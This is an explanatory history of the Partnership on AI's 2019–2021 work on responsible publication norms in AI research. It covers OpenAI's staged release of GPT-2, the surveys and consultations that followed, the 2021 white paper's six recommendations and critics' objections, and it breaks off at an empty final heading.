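# The Partnership on AI and responsible publication norms, 2019–2021

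## The Partnership's commitment to open research and the test posed by GPT-2

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose members, or "partners", are companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. It studies how artificial intelligence affects society and recommends practices to the people who build it. Between 2019 and 2021 it worked on publication norms, which are shared expectations about what AI researchers disclose, when, to whom and after what review. The subject was awkward for the Partnership because openness was among its founding commitments. It took up the subject after one of its partners, the AI laboratory OpenAI, announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and declined to release it in full.

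### The founding and the tenets

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was one of the Partnership's founders. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that it aimed to provide a forum for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI. The founders also wanted to agree on best practices for the harder ethical questions. The five companies and Apple initially funded the Partnership through multi-year grants, according to the Partnership on AI.

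Apple joined the Partnership in January 2017, and the board added members from outside the founding companies. AFP's *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017) named Dario Amodei of OpenAI among them. Others came from the University of California, Berkeley, the MacArthur Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. OpenAI was already a partner when the research institute Data & Society joined later in 2017, in a group that included Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By the end of 2019, the Partnership had more than 100 partners in 13 countries.

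The Partnership on AI has eight founding commitments, which it calls its tenets. They ask little of members, because *Tenets* says only that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them and provides for no check on whether they do.

Two of the Partnership's eight tenets mention openness. The third commits members to "open research and dialogue on the ethical, social, economic ...". In the eighth, members strive for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers" to help achieve the other goals.

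Other tenets favour caution. The fourth is that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. The sixth commits members to working to keep research communities socially responsible and to promoting safeguards and technologies that do no harm. A laboratory that thought a piece of work too dangerous to publish could therefore cite these tenets as grounds for withholding it.

In their press release, which the computer scientist Greg Hager (2016) quoted the next day in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, the founders also announced that members would conduct research together and "publish research under an open license". The research areas included ethics, fairness, privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and the reliability and robustness of the technology.

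### Two readings of the third tenet

How much openness the members promised depends on how the third tenet is read. On a narrow reading, they promised it only for the study of AI's effects, such as research on bias, jobs and law. A company could then keep a new model entirely secret and still honour the commitment, provided it was open about what such models might do to society. On a wide reading, the members committed themselves to open AI research in general, so a decision to hold back a model needs defending.

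The wording favours the narrow reading, since the phrase about implications most naturally applies to both "research" and "dialogue". The press release also favours it, since the open licence covers the members' joint work in the listed areas, not what each company does in its own laboratories. Quartz's 2016 report on the founding also described a promise of open research on particular topics, including transparency, accountability and fairness. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because reliability and robustness are technical subjects, and research on them is hard to separate from AI research proper.

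The eighth tenet somewhat supports the wide reading, but it concerns a culture among colleagues and does not mention publication. Scientists can be open with one another about work that they keep from the public. The field's habits are a better argument for the wide reading. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) describes a community with historically strong norms of openness, including demands that researchers release their code and datasets. People from that community would probably have understood "open research" according to those norms.

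*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, an April 2019 post by Partnership staff members Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, called openness a long and deeply held value in the field. It gave the example that the Partnership "has a commitment to open research in its foundational tenets", but left out the tenet's words about ethical, social, economic and legal implications. The annual report for 2019, which opens with the Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), restored those words less than a year later. It repeats the tenet almost word for word and adds the purpose of maximising AI's benefits and addressing its potential risks.

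The narrow reading fits the text better. The staff made the remark in passing, in a post about something else, and it did not change the tenets. But it is good evidence of how people inside the organisation understood their commitment when GPT-2 tested it.

The tenets have not been prominent since, and their current status is a little unclear. The menu of the Partnership on AI's website still had an entry for them in autumn 2022. By October 2026 the entry had gone, and the *About Us* page now gives a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion), none of which mentions openness in research. However, the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) refers to upholding "the tenets that guide us", without listing them. OpenAI is still listed as a partner.

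### What OpenAI withheld, and why

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes in text and estimates which word comes next. By repeating this, it can continue a passage for as long as the user likes. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call their trained values the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

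OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 had set records on several tests without being specially trained for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. Its translations and summaries were much worse than those of specialised systems. GPT-2 drew attention for its prose. It could produce a page or more of coherent text in the style of whatever the user had typed, although it often took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. Other samples repeated themselves, changed subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

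OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It kept back three things: the weights of the full model, the training dataset and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to

- write misleading news articles,
- impersonate others online,
- automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and
- automate spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

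These kinds of harm already existed. The worry was that a machine that writes passable text on demand would make each of them cheaper to cause at scale.

OpenAI did not try to keep the techniques behind GPT-2 secret, because it considered them so central to AI research that nobody could control work on them without slowing the whole field. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and release their own version. It hoped that initially limiting the number of organisations able to do so would give the research community time to discuss the consequences. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with long-running debates about publishing work that others could misuse.

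OpenAI had already written in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. This division, with less openness about the systems and more about their implications, is close to the narrow reading of the Partnership's third tenet. On that reading, OpenAI broke no promise in February 2019 when it withheld the model but published its reasoning about the model's effects at some length.

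Reactions were still divided. According to a retrospective from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, many machine-learning researchers suspected a bid for publicity and objected that they could not check the results, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt.

### The staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, and watching for misuse in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a later OpenAI report, presents the whole sequence from February onwards as a staged release. This makes the sequence look more planned than it was. The February announcement contained no timetable for larger versions, only a plan to return to the subject, and MIT Technology Review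 described the May announcement as a revision of the company's stance.

| 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first tool for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, template agreement for sharing models |
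| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detection model |

(OpenAI's May update gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models, which the company afterwards corrected.)

OpenAI released the 355-million version in May because it judged that this version carried a substantially lower risk of misuse than the full model and that many others could already train something similar. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and Cornell University had surveyed people on how believable they found the text. On a ten-point scale, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI explained that the last increase in size added little credibility, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. This argument works only because the 774-million model was already public. Other developers had also produced larger language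 models by then, and OpenAI completed the sequence of releases partly to give the field a worked example.

Alongside the public releases, OpenAI gave selected researchers early use of the larger models. This was a form of vetted access, which means giving code, data or a model only to people or organisations that someone has checked. Four institutions took part. Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text.

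The agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise barred a partner from passing the model on or using it commercially. The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. The scheme therefore widened access to the model but gave OpenAI a veto over some of what outsiders wrote about it. Each agreement also took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a system giving researchers access to several models after a single check might work better.

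### The dinner of March 2019

A few weeks after the announcement, in early March, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner for members of the AI community. They wanted to find out whether pre-publication review, an assessment of a work's possible harms before publication, could work in AI. OpenAI was not a neutral host, since its own decision had prompted the event and Amodei, who had joined the Partnership's board in 2017, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

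The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company rather than voting on GPT-2 itself. The company had made an advance with possible malicious uses, and the panel had to decide whether to publish the research paper, code, training data and finished model. Leibowicz and colleagues report that groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in models that converse and understand what they read. The Partnership's working group on the social and societal influences of AI later ran the same exercise at its own meeting.

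Much of the discussion was ordinary risk assessment. Panels asked how likely and how serious malicious uses were, what resources an attacker would need, and whether good uses could be separated from bad ones. They also considered that waiting would delay the benefits.

Timing proved harder. Another laboratory may reach the same result and publish it, so withholding a result might delay its release by only a few months or years. Participants found it more realistic to think about delaying publication than about suppressing it. Even delay was difficult to manage, because news of a large project can leak and force an organisation to publish before it is ready.

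A delay helps only if somebody uses it. Here the participants looked to coordinated disclosure, the computer-security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. (Leibowicz and colleagues use an older name, "responsible disclosure".) The finder of a bug notifies the software's maker and allows time to repair it. The post acknowledges that the analogy with AI is imperfect. Convincing fake video is a more widespread problem than most security bugs, and no single maker can issue a repair. The practical questions were how much warning defenders would need and whether a few central organisations could do the defending.

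Many participants thought all of this came too late in a project. Researchers can change direction more easily at the design stage than after they have finished, and if a project looks likely to do serious harm, it may be better not to start it. Raising the risks early also leaves more time to prepare for them. This moves the decision from publication to the choice of what to research.

### Three answers from twenty researchers

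After the dinner, the hosts gave a short survey to 20 AI researchers, a sample that Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific. Some respondents held that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, others thought that review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and the rest favoured sharing within trusted groups. The post describes all three groups as significant but gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell which was the largest.

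The respondents did agree that if the AI community decided to restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review rather than leave each organisation to design its own.

A much larger survey from the same year suggests that the three-way split exaggerated the conflict. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues received responses from 524 researchers who had had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of all respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Yet most also supported sharing every aspect of research openly.

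These answers are compatible because the survey asked about review and sharing separately, whereas the categories reported from the dinner treated them as opposing positions. The survey also defined review only as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, so someone could support it and still expect nearly everything to be published. The survey by Zhang and colleagues had a response rate of only 17%, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

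In the survey, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On the whole, respondents wanted the sharing of code, training data and models to be encouraged but not required. By that standard, OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to publish the GPT-2 paper but withhold the full weights broke less with the field's norms than the reaction suggests. Withholding the training code and data still mattered, because other researchers need them to replicate a result.

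The answers given after the dinner nonetheless anticipated the positions in the later debate. The belief that openness should remain the rule in almost all cases is the starting point for critics of publication norms. Sharing within trusted groups was the approach OpenAI later tried with its four research partners. Pre-publication review became a central concern of the Partnership, which began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019 and issued a white paper in May 2021. The respondents' wish for a common standard gave an organisation like the Partnership a reason to act, since a single laboratory can set rules for its own researchers but not for its competitors.

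## The Partnership's case for publication norms and its six recommendations

A common standard would achieve little unless researchers accepted some responsibility for how their work was later used. At the Partnership's meetings on the subject, some researchers did not, because they thought their job was to advance the science. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The Partnership sided with the second group and gave its reasons in the project's white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

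### Why researchers, and why together

The Partnership's main argument was that researchers cannot separate their work from their obligations to other people, because they are members of society and know more than anyone else about what their techniques can do. It added that governments and companies fund AI research because they expect it to have effects. Researchers who accept funding on those terms can hardly leave responsibility for considering the effects to others.

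The argument from expertise supports some duties better than others. A machine-learning researcher can say how well a technique works and how much data and computing power it needs. Predicting who will use it to harm whom takes a different skill, and the Partnership on AI conceded on its project page that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. The white paper also calls for help from other disciplines, regulators, companies and publishers.

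Fields such as biosecurity and computer security routinely handle dangerous information and have developed norms for publishing it. The Partnership thought that AI had advanced too quickly in the previous decade for its researchers to develop similar norms. Competition made this worse, since researchers under pressure to publish before their rivals have less time to think about consequences.

The remaining argument was that organisations acting alone undercut one another. The project page lists eight ways this could happen. In one, an organisation delays releasing a system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. The cautious organisation loses its lead and the public gains no protection. A shared norm would help only if the competitor followed it, and the Partnership had no way to enforce one.

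### Lessons from computer security and bird flu

The Partnership looked to other fields for procedures that AI researchers could borrow. Attendees at the March 2019 dinner had already found that coordinated disclosure works poorly for fake video. The weakness is in human eyesight, so someone who discovers a way to make realistic fake video has no obvious person to tell.

According to the Partnership on AI, one possibility is to warn researchers who work on detecting fake video. But anyone can claim to be one, checking takes effort, and those who are turned away may complain of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people without revealing that the technique exists, which may itself be dangerous.

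The comparison with computer security may also make openness look safer than it is. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on the project's reading list, warns that the AI debate had borrowed heavily from this one field and that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI. The example of fake video suggests why. Publishing a software flaw pressures the maker to fix it, but nobody can fix human eyesight in the same way, so publishing research on fake video helps defenders mainly by helping them build detectors.

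Experts had tried to restrict publication in biology. By late 2011 two teams had submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on altering the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel with no legal power over publication, to review the drafts. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported that all 23 members recommended removing key details and giving them only to researchers who needed them.

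The board reversed its position in March 2012. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), it voted to recommend full publication of both revised papers, unanimously for one and 12–6 for the other. Members had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the redacted details and no agency would take on the job.

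The Partnership on AI concluded that the power of such a board is unclear, because after the reversal no one could know whether the original advice would have been followed. Holtcamp's account suggests a more practical weakness. The journals and the researchers had agreed to the redactions, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for sharing the missing details, but the scheme had no system for giving vetted people access to them. AI had no such system either.

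The Partnership still encouraged the AI field to explore creating its own advisory board. The US government had set up the biosecurity board after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped that people in AI would act before a comparable event.

### The menu of release options

Redaction is one of many ways to limit publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, grouped these options by content, timing and distribution. Both contributed to the Partnership's project, whose list of options uses the same three headings and adds a fourth, terms of use.

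| Decision | Options on the Partnership's menu |
|---|---|
| When | Once safeguards are ready; in stages; on a date announced in advance; after an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result; or after a fresh assessment on a set date |
| To whom | Trusted collaborators, particular academics or other experts; anyone who asks and passes a check; trusted journalists; or everyone |
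| Which parts | The findings in more or less detail; all or some of the data; a smaller or altered model; part of the code; or only an interface to the finished system |
| On what terms | No passing on to others; use for stated purposes only; consultation with the original team before any wider release |

These options hinder different people. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish finished software, which almost anyone can misuse, from data, models and code, which are dangerous in the hands of people with some technical skill. Even the idea that something is possible can be a hazard if it had not occurred to the people who would misuse it. Withholding a finished program therefore stops an amateur but not a capable team that can rebuild it from the paper. An interface lets people use a system without getting its code, and the owner can limit how much they use it.

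The Partnership on AI expected such measures to make misuse less convenient and give others time to prepare, but not to prevent misuse for ever. Ovadya and Whittlestone add a reason to start cautiously, which is that people can widen access to a technology later but generally cannot take it back. They call this the "access ratchet". They cite Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time. Its creators did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. This is weak evidence for withholding code because companies were also competing for the engineers who could have built such a product.

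Restricting publication also harms science by making results harder to replicate, and an author who waits to publish can lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership suggested that such an author could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. When the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published.

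The Partnership's menu asked the field to consider safety in decisions it was already making about what to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories consistently published systems that others could run, and that many left out the data, models or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

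### The consultations of 2020

The Partnership tested its ideas at public and academic events. On 13 and 20 May 2020 it held two public meetups with a Canadian non-profit, which led to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The institute made six proposals:

- Give editors tools for deciding what to publish, such as panels of outside experts, and record which papers they reject as too risky.
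- Allow extra pages for negative results.
- Set up a network of peers to assess the risks and benefits of models from the viewpoint of people in different social positions.
- Require broader impact statements, which are passages on a paper's possible effects on society.
- Require researchers to publish what they expect to find, and its likely effects, before they start.
- Make risk part of peer review, with stricter requirements for riskier papers.

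For the last of these, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sketched a scoring system. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5 and multiply the rating by a weight for how dangerous the consequences could be. A risk with a weight of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would add 12 points. Editors would add up each reviewer's points and average the totals. They could reject a paper above a set threshold, send it to outside experts or attach conditions to its publication. Despite its apparent precision, the result would depend heavily on the weights, which the institute did not specify. The Partnership's white paper did not include such a formula.

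The institute also listed seven possible drawbacks. Stricter norms might hold back innovation, particularly by newcomers in countries with little AI research, and would probably slow publication. Publishers might feel they had lost control over what they print. Rejected work might circulate in a "black market" where nobody scrutinised it, and readers might trust risky work too readily because a journal had approved it. Those who controlled publication could exclude marginalised researchers. Companies could use the language of responsible release to suppress findings that hurt their interests.

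The institute thought that the benefits of stricter norms outweighed the danger of a black market, since researchers in universities and companies need recognised publications for their careers. This is plausible for most academics but less so for anyone content to post code online. The institute also proposed a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, to guard against unfair exclusion. That would make editors more accountable, but malicious readers could also use a list of work rejected as too dangerous to learn where to look.

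The academic event was a full-day workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That year, NeurIPS had begun to require broader impact statements and to ask reviewers to flag ethical problems. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports that some people saw the changes as a crucial first step, while others doubted that AI researchers were well placed to reason about the effects of their work, or thought that the job needed different expertise and other participants.

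The organisers, including Rosie Campbell of the Partnership, gave most of the day to panel discussions. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Campbell (2021) explained that much of the argument had taken place on social media, which did not always lend itself to productive disagreement. The panels covered subjects including ethical oversight in peer review, harms from AI research and the responsible publication of language models. The organisers also accepted 15 papers.

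### The white paper and the harms it names

Campbell led the writing of the white paper, which appeared on 6 May 2021. People from Google, Nature Machine Intelligence and several universities and non-profits contributed to it, and others from OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft commented on it. The Partnership on AI cautioned that the text did not represent the views of any particular member. The recommendations were for discussion and did not bind members.

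The paper is about "downstream consequences", the effects of research on society, usually through its later use. It covers papers, preprints, blog posts and code, but mostly leaves aside funding and the release of products. The harms it names are accidents, unintended consequences, inappropriate applications, malicious use and other systemic harms. Its examples include

- surveillance of vulnerable groups by face recognition,
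- attempts to predict criminality or sexual orientation from photographs,
- biased datasets,
- chatbots that produce abuse or dangerous medical advice,
- automated misinformation, and
- fake videos of people who have not consented to them.

Nearly all of these had already happened or were close to existing technology. The list does not include the loss of human control over advanced AI, which worried some researchers at the time.

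Two of the six recommendations are for researchers, two are for research leaders, and two are for conferences and journals. The Partnership briefly used face-swapping video as an example, which can be extended to show how the recommendations fit together. Suppose a team invents a method that can put a person's face into a video using one photograph, where earlier methods needed several hundred.

### Recommendations for researchers

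**1. Disclose more in papers.** The Partnership asked authors to report three things, whether or not a conference required them.

The first is the paper's contribution and motivation. Authors should make clear whether they offer a new technique or a small improvement, and what it is for. The face-swapping team would explain that its method needs only one photograph and could mention digital effects in films as a legitimate use. It could also point readers to algorithms that detect altered images.

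The Partnership also recommended that authors discuss downstream consequences. As a rule of thumb, the amount of original reflection should be proportional to the size of the contribution. Otherwise, every paper on face swapping would repeat the same general warning about fake video. A paper that makes a minor improvement can cite an earlier discussion. This team has more to explain, because its method exposes people who have only one picture online, whereas earlier methods mainly threatened people with many pictures.

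The rule has a weakness, which the Partnership acknowledged in a footnote, since a small improvement can be the one that makes a harmful technology practical. It thought a separate review, the subject of its sixth recommendation, could deal with such cases better than another list of familiar harms.

The last item is the computing power used. Other scientists need this figure to reproduce the work, and it helps in estimating the environmental impact. It also indicates who could copy the method. A lone harasser might manage it if the team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card, but that is much less likely if the training needed hundreds.

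**2. Make discussion of consequences normal.** The Partnership suggested holding seminars, working with people from other disciplines, asking colleagues and managers what uses they foresee, and writing fictional scenarios. The engineers on the face-swapping team probably wouldn't know how harassers obtain photographs or how victims get videos taken down, so the team might invite a specialist in online abuse to explain.

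### Recommendations for research leaders

**3. Review consequences earlier.** The Partnership recommended that laboratory heads and academic supervisors discuss a project's consequences while it is still an idea, and again as the work proceeds. The review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more scrutiny for high-stakes work. The Partnership also wanted leaders to seek the views of affected communities and publish what they learned from their reviews.

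Some companies already reviewed research before release. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that Google said in 2019 it considered the scale of benefits and risks, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the harm. But according to the Partnership on AI, companies rarely published details of these reviews, so outsiders could not tell how much attention the companies gave to effects on society.

University ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, generally protect only the people who take part in a study. A board might ask whether the actors in the team's training videos had consented, but it would not normally consider the strangers whose faces other people might later swap.

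An early review would let the face-swapping team change its design, and guests at the 2019 dinner had also favoured this timing. Ovadya and Whittlestone list safeguards for such systems, including consent from the person imitated, watermarks in the output and a central record of every altered video. The team could build these in from the start or, if the risks looked too great, work on something else. Similarly, after the bird-flu dispute, the US government began to review research proposals for biosecurity risks because, as Holtcamp explains, it is virtually impossible to control the spread of a manuscript once someone has written it.

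**4. Commend researchers who identify risks.** People who point out a danger may fear losing funding, having a paper rejected or being criticized publicly. A long review may also let a rival publish first. The Partnership therefore asked leaders to praise such people openly. If a junior member of the face-swapping team discovered that existing detectors missed its videos, the head of the laboratory should treat this as a useful finding, because otherwise the next person to notice a problem may keep quiet.

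### Recommendations for conferences and journals

**5. Grade how well authors discuss consequences.** The Partnership on AI wanted peer reviewers to judge a paper's discussion of consequences much as they already judge its treatment of earlier research, by its breadth, depth, quality, relevance and citations. A poor discussion should count against a paper, and the expected standard should again rise with the paper's contribution. Reviewers would not decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish.

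**6. Give decisions about risk to a separate process.** Experts from a range of disciplines would judge the risks. If they found a significant risk in a paper that otherwise deserved acceptance, they would look for a way to publish it in some form. For the face-swapping paper, they might remove some technical details, release a weaker model first or give the code only to vetted researchers who build detectors. NeurIPS had already tried something similar in 2020, when it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them, according to Zhang and colleagues.

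The Partnership had two reasons for keeping these tasks apart. First, someone who can check a machine-learning experiment may know little about harassment or fraud. Second, if the same reviewers graded the discussion of risks and used it to decide whether the paper was safe to publish, authors would soon learn to say less about risks. A team that frankly described the dangers of face swapping would be more likely to face rejection than one that mentioned only its use in films.

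With separate processes, the frank team earns credit for its discussion even if the panel restricts its code. The evasive team loses marks, and the panel may still review its work, because the Partnership advised against judging risk only from what authors admit. This reduces the incentive to hide risks but does not remove it, because the panel can still read the authors' discussion, and a vivid account of possible abuse may draw its attention to the paper.

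Only the sixth recommendation provides for withholding any part of a finished paper. The Partnership thought researchers should usually publish their work "as widely as possible", because the public gains the benefits and other people can find and reduce the harms. It expected conferences to use redaction and staged release only in "rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication".

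The Partnership did not define those cases, and it acknowledged that the field had not agreed on what counted as risky research. It offered an incomplete list of warning signs, such as techniques that make an activity vastly easier to do at scale, work that affects vulnerable communities, and systems that impersonate people. The face-swapping method would fit at least the last of these. But the Partnership asked only for closer scrutiny of work that showed a warning sign, so two conferences could follow all the white paper's advice and still reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

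## The critics' case and the Partnership's replies

Critics mostly objected to withholding AI research rather than to the white paper itself, and many of them wrote two years before it appeared. A few months after the white paper appeared, the Partnership on AI (2021) told the US government that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had endorsed the recommendations in an editorial. The endorsement was hardly independent, since Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, had contributed to the white paper.

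### The reactions to GPT-2

The main objections date from the weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI had withheld it only to attract attention. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The legal scholar Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, mentioned others who felt the company had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI".

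Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought both sides might have a point, according to his essay on the affair in Zeus News. He thought the fake articles could well have alarmed OpenAI's staff. In 2015 he had trained neural networks to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, and he agreed that such technology carried some risk. But the big news stories had appeared at the same time as the company's blog post, so he suspected that OpenAI had arranged the coverage. He considered a publicity stunt a poor way to start a serious discussion of misuse.

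The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had joined the Partnership in 2017, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but not the research community, use the full model. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and outsiders could not easily check how capable the model was.

These complaints concern OpenAI's motives and conduct. A laboratory can seek publicity and still be right about a danger, so the critics' other arguments matter more for publication norms. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that much of the disagreement was about facts. People disagreed about whether misuse was a greater danger than the concentration of power that secrecy can bring, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive.

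### What openness provides

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should release its model. He reasoned that researchers with the code could test surprising claims and build on them without first redoing the work. Zhang trusted OpenAI's results because the company had earned a good reputation by sharing its earlier research, but he worried that other laboratories would copy its secrecy and that some would lie about their results.

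He also argued that publicity is a defence. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but deception works less well on people who expect it. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter them, and in Zhang's view society was largely unharmed because everybody knew about it.

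This is a better argument for publicity than for releasing a model. A paper and some samples can show people that machines write convincing text, and OpenAI had published both. Zhang answered that few people outside the field read a research blog, whereas websites and artworks built on open code reach a wide audience. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, questioned the comparison with Photoshop and the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

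People who build defences against a model's misuse may need access to the model. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, and found that such models could also detect the fake news they generated. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. It reports that Grover's lead author criticised OpenAI for keeping GPT-2 from researchers who could have looked for defences.

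Shevlane doubted that detectors would help much. Websites would have to pay to check everything their users wrote, users would have to accept this, and models might one day write text that no detector could tell from a person's. He asked Grover's lead author why, if releasing Grover with its detector made the world safer, releasing a thousand machine guns with a thousand bulletproof vests would make it more dangerous. The lead author agreed that not everyone should have machine guns, but thought that people working on defences should.

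His team had acted on a similar principle when it decided not to release a large version of Grover to the public, as Crootof notes. The argument from defence therefore supports vetted access more strongly than open release. EFF itself asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

Vetted access does less for people without connections. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told a panel that OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources. More broadly, EFF feared that if a respected laboratory ignored the expectation of openness, others might too. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to withhold their data and code, and that expectation encourages them to share.

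The Partnership agreed with most of this. In its white paper, it said that it mainly wanted more openness, through fuller disclosure, and conceded that redaction and staged release arguably conflict with scientific norms. It also worried that researchers might feel pressure to pursue only work with a clear social benefit, although much valuable fundamental research had no obvious use at first, and that reviewers might misjudge harmless work and reject it. The Partnership offered little protection against either danger beyond keeping restrictions rare and continually reassessing the trade-off.

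### Whether withholding works

Lipton could not see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding GPT-2. In the essay that Zeus News carries, he described the model as good but ordinary science that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two. A reader reminded him that OpenAI had only wanted to gain time for discussion. Lipton replied that OpenAI's attempted answer was not convincing.

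Events soon supported him, at least in part. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had reproduced the full model at Brown University. They put the weights online before OpenAI released its own in November. Withholding the model had given the students a reason to copy it, because according to Shevlane they had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access from OpenAI.

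Other developers held back. Crootof describes how Connor Leahy, working independently, reproduced the full model and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to help establish norms for responsible release. AI21 Labs released a text generator only as large as models that were already public. OpenAI's example thus influenced developers it had no authority over, but one team's release undid much of the benefit of the others' restraint.

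This supports the Partnership's case for shared norms, but even a well-coordinated field could not have kept GPT-2 scarce for long. By 2024, a model of its class cost about $20 to train from scratch, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that even a delay could make a substantial difference if it gave people time to build defences. EFF disagreed, expecting powerful institutions to reproduce the research while the public remained poorly informed about the risks. It also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", because responsible disclosure aims at eventual publication and OpenAI had set no date. Hugh Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for particularly dangerous deceptive technologies, but he too wanted OpenAI to commit to a date. The Partnership later included this approach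 among its options.

Practising on a model that did not need such caution could still be useful. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that early work on norms would be worthwhile if much more dangerous systems were likely soon, but less valuable if they were far off. OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 only four years after GPT-2, which supports starting early.

### Foresight and box-ticking

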